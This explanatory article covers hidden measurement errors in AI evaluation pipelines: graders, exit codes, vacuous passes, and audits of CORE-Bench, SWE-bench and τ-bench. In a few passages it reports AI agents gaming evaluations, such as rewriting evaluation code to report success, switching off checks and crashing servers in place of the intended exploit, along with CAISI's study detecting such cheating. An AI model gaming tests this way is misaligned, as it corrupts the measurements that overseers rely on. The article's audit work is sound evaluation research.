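# Can an Evaluation Pipeline Be Verified as Honest? Hidden Measurement Errors and the Limits of Testing the Evaluator

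## What is an evaluation pipeline, and what would make one honest?

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which an evaluator gives the system a task, applies a rule to its output, and reports a pass, a failure or a score. The system under test is the model, agent or program whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluation pipeline is everything between that system and the reported result: the tasks, the prompts, the environment the system works in, the software that runs it, the rule that grades it and the arithmetic that combines the grades into one number.

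Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. They object that most benchmarks for agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) reduce a long run of actions to pass or fail. Anyone who relies on that result is trusting the pipeline as well as the system it tests. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, treat the pipeline as a measuring instrument, which means it can be wrong.

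### One task on its way to a score

In an invented task, an agent gets a folder of delivery records and must write a script that computes the mean delivery time for March. The right answer is a little over 96 minutes.

A flaw in the task text can make an agent fail even when it does everything the text asks. For example, the text might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one folder. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found this kind of flaw.

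The next component is the harness, the software that presents tasks, runs the system, records what happens and calls the grader. Anthropic also uses "agent harness", or scaffold, for the tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. A scaffold is part of the system under test if the claim is about the agent as a whole. The harness wraps the task text in a prompt, where it might put the delivery records before the question. If the prompt is longer than the model can accept, some servers drop the end of it without warning, as El Filali and Bedar describe. The model then never receives the question, and the harness logs a wrong answer.

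As the agent opens files, edits them and runs commands, the harness keeps a transcript, which is the full record of one attempt, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and the grader's decision. Each attempt needs to start in a clean environment. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an advantage from the git history (the log of earlier file versions) left by previous attempts. If a leftover script contained the March figure, the agent could complete our task by copying it.

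If the agent replies in prose, the pipeline must extract the answer, often with a regular expression (a pattern that matches text of a certain form). A pattern written for "Answer: 96.12" won't match "the mean comes to 96.12 minutes", but the code must still record a result. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their own pipeline on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For one model, the pattern extracted an answer from only 44% of items, and the code marked the other 56% as incorrect. Some of those answers were presumably wrong anyway, but the score doesn't show how many.

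The extracted answer goes to the grader, which is the code, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Software engineers use the broader term "test oracle" for any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a stored answer, a second program that does the same job, or an expert. The grader is the pipeline's test oracle, and it may be a poor one. For example, Anthropic reports that the grading on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, penalised "96.12" because the expected value was "96.124991…".

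The pipeline then aggregates the grades into a score. Suppose the agent has a 0.75 probability of success on each of three independent attempts. The chance of at least one success, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance of three successes, called pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. Both measures are legitimate, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, points out that the choice changes what the evaluation measures. If an evaluator publishes one under the other's name, checking individual grades won't reveal the error. Missing grades can also cause errors, because an average needs a value for every attempt. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that one public leaderboard had stored ungraded attempts as failures.

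The last step, putting the score in a table beside other scores, can also go wrong. Grading code changes within weeks, while old scores stay in the table. Liu observes that a model submitted in February and another submitted in July may appear in the same column although different code graded them. The ranking can then be misleading even if each score is correct under its own version of the code.

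### Silent and loud errors

Some faults are obvious, such as a crashed harness, a missing file, or a run that hangs. These loud errors waste time but rarely fool anyone. A silent error is a pipeline fault that yields a plausible result and no error message. Li and colleagues exclude loud errors from their study because a crash is a problem of software quality, while a silent error undermines the evidence.

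Software testing has a similar split, which helps explain why silent errors are so much harder to catch. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs from silent bugs in the code libraries on which AI models run. Generic tools can find crash bugs. For example, a timeout catches hangs, and programs called sanitizers catch memory errors. These tools work because such failures are wrong whatever the program is for. A tester can recognize a silent bug only by comparing the output with the correct value, so finding one takes an oracle for that particular computation. The paper judges it infeasible to define universal oracles that would reliably catch every silent bug. Its claim is about libraries, but a grader that returns 0 where it should return 1 poses the same difficulty.

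In one case from Liu's audit, a leaderboard row listed a cost of $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99, because the code had counted nested calls to the model twice. Both figures are plausible for fifty customer-service tasks, so the error was easier to miss than a negative cost, which would have prompted someone to check the code the same day.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, defines the idea formally. Let M be a measurement, and let D be the distribution of values that M returns when nothing is wrong. A failing state s is "evaluation-blind" if M(s) is indistinguishable from D, up to some tolerance, and no other measurement in use gives an abnormal value. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if some function of the available signals would expose the failure but nobody has deployed it, and structural if no such function exists.

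The definition is useful but needs two amendments. First, it covers only failing systems that look healthy, but evaluations also make working systems look broken. Second, whether blindness is structural depends on which signals count as available. Bajaj's example is a bug in TRL, an open-source training library, that corrupted the training computation while the usual loss curve fell normally. Bajaj calls the blindness structural because no measurement taken during training could have flagged the bug. But a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, so the blindness is incidental if the source code and specification count as available signals.

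Whether an error is silent also depends on which output people read. Liu re-graded old transcripts from a benchmark called τ²-bench with the benchmark's own command. For four files, the command rebuilt the environment without some of the tools that the simulated customer had used. It printed a warning for each call that failed as a result, but still printed a score. Someone reading the log could have noticed the problem, but not someone reading only the score.

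### True outcome against reported outcome

The actual result of a single attempt is distinct from the result the pipeline reports. Programmers' tools traditionally show a pass in green and a failure in red, so "green" and "red" are convenient names for a reported pass and a reported failure, whether or not the report is correct.

| | Reported pass | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The system succeeded** | True green | False red |
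| **The system did not succeed** | False green | True red |

The table does not neatly cover cases where the system fails without having had a fair attempt, such as when the pipeline drops the question from the prompt. These results count as false reds because the report attributes the pipeline's error to the system. The missing file path in the delivery task is another false red.

False passes can have equally mundane causes. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes building a harness whose client and server interpreted a message differently, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success.

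A score adds up a column of this table without showing the rows. Suppose a system succeeds on 50 tasks out of 100, and the pipeline marks ten of those successes as failed and ten of the failures as passed. The reported score is 50%, which is correct, even though twenty of the verdicts are wrong. This is one reason a score that matches someone's expectation is weak evidence that the grading works.

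Someone has to decide what counts as success in an evaluation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference from score to capability into two steps. Outcome validity means that a positive result corresponds to success at the task, and task validity means that success at the task corresponds to the capability being evaluated. Shortcuts undermine task validity because they let an incapable agent succeed, and impossible tasks undermine it because even a capable agent fails.

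Their most telling case comes from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves it unchanged, so it passes 38% of the tasks. Those greens are true if success means leaving the database in the right state, but false if it means knowing the ticket rules, so someone has to settle the definition before the table can be filled in.

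### Three meanings of "honest"

So a pipeline can let its readers down in quite different ways, and the word "honest" runs three of them together.

Integrity means that someone ran the stated evaluation and nothing altered its output. Correctness means that the code does what its specification says. Validity means that the specification measures what people claim the score shows.

An invented example shows the difference. A company states that its model can understand and solve arithmetic word problems. The specification lists 100 problems, allows one attempt at each, treats "1,200" and "1200" as the same answer, and defines the score as the share solved.

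- Integrity fails alone if the code and the problems are fine, but an employee copies the score of last month's model into this month's report.
- Correctness fails alone if the employee runs the right model and reports the right file, and the problems are good, but the grader compares answers character by character and fails every "1,200".
- Validity fails alone if the run is genuine and the grader follows the specification to the letter, but a system can solve every problem by adding up all the numbers in the text. The score then shows addition, and the company is claiming comprehension.

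These faults also need different remedies. Signed logs or a witness would help with the copied score but not the comma, and a proof that the grader meets its specification would address the comma but not the bad problems. Li and colleagues make a distinction close to the one between correctness and validity. They separate faults that a competent engineer can find without knowing what the benchmark is for from those that emerge only when somebody reasons about what it should measure.

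A pipeline is valid only with respect to a particular claim. NAAIMES tells evaluators to define the "measurement construct", the specific concept or capability they want to measure, before they run anything, partly because the definition limits what they may conclude. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a limit on how much text an agent may generate. If the limit cuts the agent off early, it spoils a measurement of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, but it is simply one of the test conditions when the claim is about the agent's capacity under that limit.

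Whether an error is one of correctness or validity can also depend on which document counts as the specification. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, presents pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. Li and colleagues describe how a generic loader for multiple-choice tests treats the more stereotyped sentence as the right answer. This is a bug if the specification is the benchmark's own protocol, but if the specification calls for the generic loader, the code is correct and the specification is bad.

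### No liar required

Evaluation pipelines mostly fail to be honest by accident, and each of the three properties can fail without anyone intending to deceive. Sometimes, though, somebody is lying, and systems under test can also exploit a pipeline. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success.

Surprisingly, integrity can fail without any tampering, as it did on a leaderboard that Liu audited. To judge an attempt, the grader in τ-bench replays the reference solution in the environment the agent has just used, and that environment adds every action to a single list. The leaderboard then archived this list as the agent's own actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the complete reference solution was archived as its work.

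Each choice behind the faults in that audit was sensible on its own. Replaying the solution in the real environment is the most faithful way to find the right end state, and adding up the cost of every logged call is the natural way to avoid missing any. The faults appeared where such choices interacted, usually in components that different people had written at different times, and Liu thinks a reviewer looking at any one component would probably have passed it. Ordinary haste causes other faults. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) traces errors of 32 to 41 percentage points to a single answer-extraction pattern, in a scorer that its developers wrote late and under some time pressure.

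If good faith and competent code review are not enough, two questions remain. The first is whether anyone can show that a pipeline has no hidden faults, which concerns everything the pipeline might ever do. The second is whether anyone can tell if a particular pass or fail reflects the system being tested or a fault in the pipeline. A transcript may answer the second question for one attempt, for example by showing that the grader rejected a valid answer, without answering the first.

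## Why do a real result and a measurement error look the same from the command line?

Every reported pass or failure depends on the system under test and on the evaluation pipeline at once. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the dependence out for a benchmark b and a model m:

S_b(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with the dataset D. P turns it into prompts, I runs the model on them, E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades into the score S. The model enters only at I, and everything else on the right-hand side is part of the pipeline. A change to any of these five stages can move the score even when the model stays the same.

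Someone who sees only the score can't work out what produced it, because many combinations of model and pipeline give the same value. For a single attempt, true and false passes look alike, as do true and false failures. A failure may mean that the agent lacked the skill, lacked a tool, or declined to try. Kirgis and colleagues describe models that refuse a task outright and others that stop working on it without explanation, and benchmarks score both as failures.

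### What an exit code means

A program started from the command line reports its outcome as an exit code, a whole number from 0 to 255. The shell, which reads and runs typed commands, treats 0 as success and any other number as failure. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell's manual, explains that the shell uses this convention so that there is one well-defined way to indicate success and many ways to indicate failure.

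Some failure codes have fixed meanings. Bash returns 127 if it can't find a command, 126 if it finds the command but can't execute it, and 128 + N if signal N killed it. A program killed by signal 9 therefore gives 137.

Suppose a harness runs its grader as a separate program and treats exit code 0 as a pass and any other code as a failure. If someone renames the grader's file, Bash returns 127 for every attempt, and the harness records them all as failures. The exit code distinguishes a missing grader from a wrong answer, but the harness checks only whether it is zero.

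*Exit codes*, a page in the documentation for the popular Python test runner pytest, lists seven codes. Code 0 means that all tests passed, and 1 that some failed. The others indicate an interruption by the user (2), an internal error (3), a mistyped command (4), a run that collected no tests (5) and too many warnings (6). Only code 1 means that a test ran and failed, but a harness that checks only whether the code is zero treats all six non-zero codes the same way.

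### How a misleading code comes about

Shell users often join commands with the sign |, so that each reads the output of the one before. The manual's name for such a chain is a pipeline, but "shell pipe" will keep it apart from the evaluation pipeline. A typical one is:

```
pytest | tee results.log
```

The second command, `tee`, copies its input to the screen and to a file. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command. Since `tee` nearly always succeeds, the pipeline returns 0 even when pytest has returned 1, and a harness that relies on that exit code records a pass even though the log file shows failures.

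An option called `pipefail` fixes this by returning the rightmost non-zero exit code, but only if someone turns it on. The ksh93 shell introduced it in 1998. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked for it to be added to POSIX, the common standard for Unix shells, arguing that people who write shell pipes usually expect every command in them to succeed. The standard's maintainers accepted the request.

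People sometimes suppress failures on purpose, for example so that a script can go on to upload its log. In `pytest || true`, the shell runs `true`, a command that does nothing and returns 0, whenever pytest fails. Failures can also be hidden less visibly. A Bash script normally returns the exit code of the last command it ran, so a final line that prints "finished" can make a failed run return 0. Starting a command in the background also returns 0, because the shell doesn't wait for the command to finish.

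Some runs execute no tests at all. In *Unittest*, a discussion among Python developers about whether such a run should fail, one participant described test files that never ran because someone had forgotten the line that starts them. pytest's exit code 5 catches this kind of mistake, but some users find it a nuisance because a filter can legitimately leave a file with no tests to run. pytest's documentation points them to a plugin that customises the code. The build tool Pants gained an option to stop treating code 5 as a failure, according to a commit message reproduced by Coveralls (2025). With that option on, a mistyped filter that removes every test no longer causes a failure either.

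Skipped tests are a harder case, since somebody usually meant to skip them. Python 3.12 began to return an error when all of a file's tests were skipped. A user called fishy reported this as a bug in *3.12 starts to return an error*, and showed that for the same kind of run the previous version had printed "Ran 11 tests in 0.000s", followed by "OK (skipped=11)". The developers agreed and removed the error. CPython's *GH-113661*, which made the change, explains that the error was meant to detect test suites that the runner had never found, and the runner had found these. Removing it is sensible for a programmer who knows what they skipped, but it means that an evaluator can see "OK" for a run in which no test checked anything, with an elapsed time of zero as the main hint.

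The code-hosting site GitHub follows a similar convention. According to its *Status checks* page, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't block a merge, even if the project requires that job. But according to *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter skips the whole workflow, the check stays pending and blocks the merge. The check didn't run in either case, and the reported status depends on whether the condition that skipped it was set on the job or on the workflow.

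Evaluations of language models have an additional source of error, because the pipeline has to turn free text into a verdict. Berriche and colleagues ran SecEval, a benchmark of security questions, with its original limit of five tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per answer. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it rejected every request. The harness graded the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% rather than zero because a few letters in those messages happened to match the right choice. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

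Time limits can have the same effect on agents. Kirgis and colleagues note that when timeouts interrupt runs, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy. If the harness scores every timeout as a failure, the score doesn't show whether the server or the agent was slow.

### Two runs with the same output

The delivery task from the previous section can be stretched to five months, with one mean to compute for each. Two teams test different agents on it, and both see this:

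```
$ evaluate deliveries
January    PASS
February   PASS
March      FAIL
April      FAIL
May        FAIL
2 passed, 3 failed (40%)
$ echo $?
0
```

The command `echo $?` prints the exit code of the command before it. The 0 here means only that the harness ran to the end.

In the first run, the grader extracts the number from each answer and accepts it if it lies within 0.01 of the right value. In the second, somebody has replaced that comparison with a check that the two pieces of text are identical. The stored records contain the answers as well as the verdicts:

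| Month | Right answer | First agent's answer | Second agent's answer | Verdict in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88.40 | 88.40 | 88.40 | Pass |
| February | 91.75 | 91.75 | 91.75 | Pass |
| March | 96.12 | 69.12 | 96.12 minutes | Fail |
| April | 90.50 | 105.00 | 90.5 | Fail |
| May | 87.30 | 78.30 | 78.30 | Fail |

The first agent solved two tasks and the second solved four. Nobody could learn this from the terminal, or from the records if the harness had saved only the verdicts. This is why Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the agent's submission.

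Saved answers also let the evaluator repair the score by running a corrected grader over the stored outputs without querying the model again, which Berriche and colleagues call re-scoring. Here it would raise the second agent's score to 80%. Because the answers are unchanged, the whole difference must come from the grader.

Re-scoring can't recover an answer that the model couldn't give. The stored outputs for GPT-5.4 on SecEval were error messages, so anyone who opened the file would have seen the fault, but there was nothing to grade. Berriche and colleagues had to fix the limit and generate new answers. The records also don't settle every dispute. If the stored value for March were wrong, they would show that the agent and the grader disagree, but someone would have to check the delivery data to find out which was right.

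### One pass rate, three success rates

A short equation shows how much the terminal leaves open. Let p be the true success rate, the share of attempts in which the system really succeeds, and let q be the reported pass rate. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of true successes it passes. Its specificity, t, is the share of true failures it fails. Reported passes come from two places: the grader passes a share s of the successes, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − t of the failures. So

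q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Both teams saw q = 0.40. Three different pairs of values for s and t turn that into three different success rates:

| s | t | The equation becomes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 = p | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 = 0.5p | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 = p + 0.25(1 − p) | 0.20 |

The top row shows the first team's run, with a grader that makes no mistakes. The middle row shows the second team's run, where the text comparison passed two of the four right answers and correctly failed the one wrong answer. The bottom row would fit a third team whose agent solved one of the five tasks and whose grader had a tolerance loose enough to pass one of the four wrong answers. All three terminals would show 40%, even though the best agent succeeds four times as often as the worst.

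Solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The evaluator knows q but also needs s and t, which the output doesn't show. Without any information about them, a pass rate of 0.40 is consistent with any true success rate. An agent that never succeeds can get 0.40 from a grader with a specificity of 0.6, and an agent that always succeeds can get it from a grader with a sensitivity of 0.4. The formula also breaks down when s + t = 1, because the denominator is zero. Such a grader passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so if it passes 40% of all answers at random, q is about 0.40 for every system tested.

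Even rough knowledge of the grader narrows the possible range of p considerably. If s and t are both at least 0.9, then p must lie between about 0.33 and 0.44. That knowledge has to come from outside the run, for instance from controls, which are cases whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows. Extra graders can sometimes supply the missing equations, under conditions that a later section covers.

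The evaluator also can't assume that s is the same for every system. The text comparison has a sensitivity of 1 for an agent that always prints bare numbers with two decimals, but 0.5 for the second team's agent, which sometimes adds a unit or drops a zero. If the evaluator measures the grader's sensitivity on one model and uses that figure for another, the second model's result could still be wrong.

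The equation as written covers only grading mistakes. To include cases like the rejected requests, p must be the share of tasks the system would complete if it had a fair attempt, and s and t must describe the whole pipeline. Under these definitions, the pipeline's sensitivity for GPT-5.4 on SecEval was close to zero, even though the code that compared letters worked as programmed.

### Passes with nothing behind them

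It is perfectly true of a run with no tests that all its tests passed. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and engineers who verify hardware have studied the problem for decades. Their main tool is the model checker, a program that takes a mathematical model of a design and determines whether a stated property holds in all its possible behaviours. A standard example of a property is

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

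The property is that an acknowledgement must eventually follow every request, at every point in every possible run. A design that never issues a request satisfies this property, so the model checker correctly returns a pass, but the engineers learn nothing about acknowledgements.

In a passage quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They held that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% figure summarizes one group's experience, and "always" seems too strong. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which the people doing the verification didn't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. This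 may be because a design can keep a feature switched off on purpose, so that no request for it ever occurs.

Beer and colleagues also defined vacuity in a way that a machine can check. A property passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing the verdict. A tool cannot try every replacement, but it only needs to try the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. In the example, the tool replaces "AF ack" with "false". Under the new property, every request must lead to a contradiction, so the property can hold only if there are no requests. If the design still passes, the part about acknowledgements did not affect the original result. Kupferman and Vardi extended this method to a much richer family of properties, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial model checkers now routinely run a vacuity check after the main check.

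*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* points out that failures can be vacuous too. The delivery task that doesn't specify where to save the script can produce one. If the agent picks the wrong folder, the grader fails the attempt whatever the script computes, so the failure is as uninformative as the pass from a design without requests.

*Bounded Loops* applies the idea to harnesses for AI agents, where the "specification" is usually a handwritten shell command or test suite. These checks don't use a model checker, and the paper finds no automatic equivalent of vacuity detection for them, so the same kind of empty pass keeps recurring unnoticed. This slightly overstates the problem, since pytest's exit code 5 is in effect an automatic vacuity check for the crudest case, a suite with no tests in it. But it can't detect a test that runs and checks nothing of interest. No exit code would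 have flagged the empty responses that passed airline tasks in τ-bench, because those responses met a real condition.

### Would a third status solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to add a third verdict besides pass and fail, "error", for attempts that the pipeline couldn't judge. Many tools already have more than two verdicts. GitHub has eight possible conclusions for a finished check, including "cancelled", "timed out" and "neutral".

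The remedy works for some of the faults above. A harness that reported code 127 as an error wouldn't count a missing grader as the agent's failure, and one that recognised a rejected request wouldn't have given GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. The remedy takes little work, and an evaluator who leaves it out discards information that the software already provides.

When the pipeline can't parse an answer, the fault might be the model's or the parser's. Someone has to decide how to label it, and the right label depends on what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they studied counted the format of an answer as part of the skill under test, so an unparsed answer on those benchmarks is not evidence of what the model knows about security. In a test of how well a model follows formatting instructions, an unparsed answer could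 be a real failure.

The score also depends on how the pipeline counts answers it cannot parse. One task in CTI-Bench, which tests knowledge of cyber threats, left them out of the total. Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, of which the code could parse two. Both were correct, so the benchmark reported 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. Nobody had judged those 998, so the true score could have been anywhere between the two figures. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with a standardised pipeline, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. They recommend publishing the rate of invalid responses with every score, which would at least have warned readers that the 100% was based on two answers.

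Even when a tool reports a third status besides pass and fail, later steps can discard it. GitHub treats "neutral" and "skipped" as successes when deciding whether a dependent check can proceed. A shell pipeline without `pipefail` returns only the last command's exit code, so piping pytest's output into another command hides both the type of failure and the fact that pytest failed.

Even in a harness that avoided all of this, the third status would cover only errors that something had detected. In the second team's run, the grader started normally, compared two pieces of text, found that they differed and returned a failure, just as it would for a wrong answer. With the third status, the terminal would print "2 passed, 3 failed, 0 errors", which would give the reader one more reason to believe the 40% score.

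## How often do evaluations of AI systems contain hidden errors, and how far do they move scores?

Nobody knows how often evaluations of AI systems contain errors. The evidence comes from audits of finished benchmarks. The share of tasks found to be faulty ranges from zero to nearly all, depending on the benchmark and the auditor. A single fault can change a model's score by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than 80.

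### Correct answers marked wrong

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under the same conditions, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. About a week later, after hearing from a researcher named Nicholas Carlini, the team announced a score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The exact percentages on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, imply these task counts:

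| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 95% | 42 of 44 |

Carlini had replaced the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code, and this alone added 36 points. The 42% may be a fair score for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but it greatly understated what the model could do. Adding the same number of points to every model's score would not have corrected the error, because the same swap raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and lowered Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%. The team could only guess at the reason.

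Corrected grading added the other 18 points. The benchmark's builders had run every task three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula for this interval is

m ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3), or roughly m ± 5s

If a computation gives the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an agent fails for a tiny difference in the last decimal places. This careful procedure therefore broke down on the results that were easiest to reproduce. Other tasks were vaguely worded, and the grader rejected valid readings. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

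The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Eight extra passes on top of 35 would make 43 out of 44, leaving one failure, but the team reports two. Perhaps one of the eight tasks, or the removed task, had already passed. The leaderboard also shows no manual regrading of the CORE-Agent run, so grading error could account for some of the 36 points credited to the scaffold.

These faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark. A grader with sensitivity s wrongly fails a share (1 − s)p of all attempts, where p is the true success rate. With a sensitivity of 0.8, close to what the regrading implies, that share is 4% when p is 0.2 and 19% when p is 0.95. An unchanged grader that rejects some correct answers therefore wrongly fails a larger share of attempts as agents improve.

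In a second audit of the same 45 tasks, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the transcripts of strong agents and found further errors. They counted 15 tasks with errors such as wrong stored answers and unsolvable questions. They also found 20 tasks with a shortcut, usually a file already in the paper's folder that contained the answer. The first correction had looked for good answers marked wrong, so it could only raise the score. Some of the 42 passes might be false greens because of the shortcuts, although the presence of a shortcut doesn't prove that an agent used it.

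It isn't always clear whether an evaluation was wrong to mark a task as failed. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench that Opus 4.5 failed because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result. The mark was wrong if the agent's job was to serve the customer, but not if its job was to reach the outcome the task's writers had planned.

### Tasks that no fair attempt could pass

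A grader can work exactly as coded on a task that is broken. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for mismatches between what a task asks and what its grader requires. To rate each task, the agent judged whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers who saw only the prompt would produce a solution that the tests accept. A fault is major if even an expert could not work out what the prompt leaves out, and minor if a competent developer could do so with some effort. A task that is clear but very hard counts as sound.

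By this standard, 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault and another 15.1% had only minor ones. One major fault, similar to the missing file path in the delivery task, is in a Terminal-Bench 2 task that requires an emulator other programs can control. The tests accept only a control connection at a path that isn't in the prompt.

Major faults affected 13% of mathematics tasks and 14% of coding tasks, but 42% of safety and alignment tasks. Rates for individual benchmarks vary even more, from none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench to 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench. A rate near 100% suggests either that every task shares one fault or that the auditor misunderstood the benchmark.

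The auditor makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, which is an estimate of its precision, the share of reported faults that are real. Its recall, the share of real faults that it reports, is harder to measure. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and the auditor found 14 of those, or 67%. The true share of faulty tasks is then roughly

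flagged share × precision ÷ recall = 25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 28%

So the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel. But the recall Wang and colleagues measured ranged from 63% to 83% across three benchmarks, which would put the result between 23% and 30%. They also measured precision on different benchmarks from recall, and they could measure recall only against faults that people had already found.

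The effect on scores is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, removing the flagged tasks raises average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the detailed results list the leading SWE-bench Verified entry's rise from 79.2% to 90.8% as 11.6%, although the relative gain is nearly 15%. These gains come from removing tasks with minor faults as well as those with major ones. Removing only the tasks with major faults raises the same entry by 4.9 points, to 84.1%.

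Even the smaller gain may not be entirely due to faulty tasks. Scores rise after filtering if agents did worse on the removed tasks than on the others, which could happen because those tasks were faulty or because they were hard. An auditor who removed every task that most agents fail would raise scores towards 100% without finding any faults. This is a serious concern here because the auditor had seen the agents' transcripts. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that, on most benchmarks, agents had passed a fair number of the flagged tasks. Reviewers also fully agreed with 23 of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified. The major faults are therefore mostly real, but nobody has worked out how many of the 4.9 points they account for.

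Estimates of the fault rate in SWE-bench Verified also vary with the auditor. When Wang and colleagues' auditor read only the task files, it found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks, about 4%. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark for its internal evaluations. On the related SWE-bench Pro, Wang and colleagues found major faults in 85 of 731 tasks, about 12%.

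Problems written by experts can also contain errors. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, about three times the rate that Wang and colleagues found for mathematics in general. One possible reason is that few people can solve such problems, so few can notice a wrong answer.

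METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, overhauled its suite of 170 tasks in January 2026. It removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the suite in total (METR, 2026). Usually, these tasks had a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way for agents to pass without doing the work.

### Passes without the work

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe searching for false passes in old transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its authors implemented it, regardless of what the model understood. A background page from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that a pass misleads the evaluator whenever it defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated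 rule.

Several AI models read each transcript and rated their confidence that it contained cheating on a scale from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case when the average was at least 5. It found the following:

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
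| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These percentages look small partly because they are shares of all transcripts, not just passes. If agents passed 24% of the CVE-Bench runs, for example, 4.8% of transcripts would be a fifth of the passes. The false passes were also concentrated in a few models. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the nine other models, so the error inflated only some of the scores being compared.

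Other groups report larger effects. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for auditing agent benchmarks and found that faults can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate by 33%. NIST's page also cites an experiment in which Scale AI, an evaluation company, blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, and the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%.

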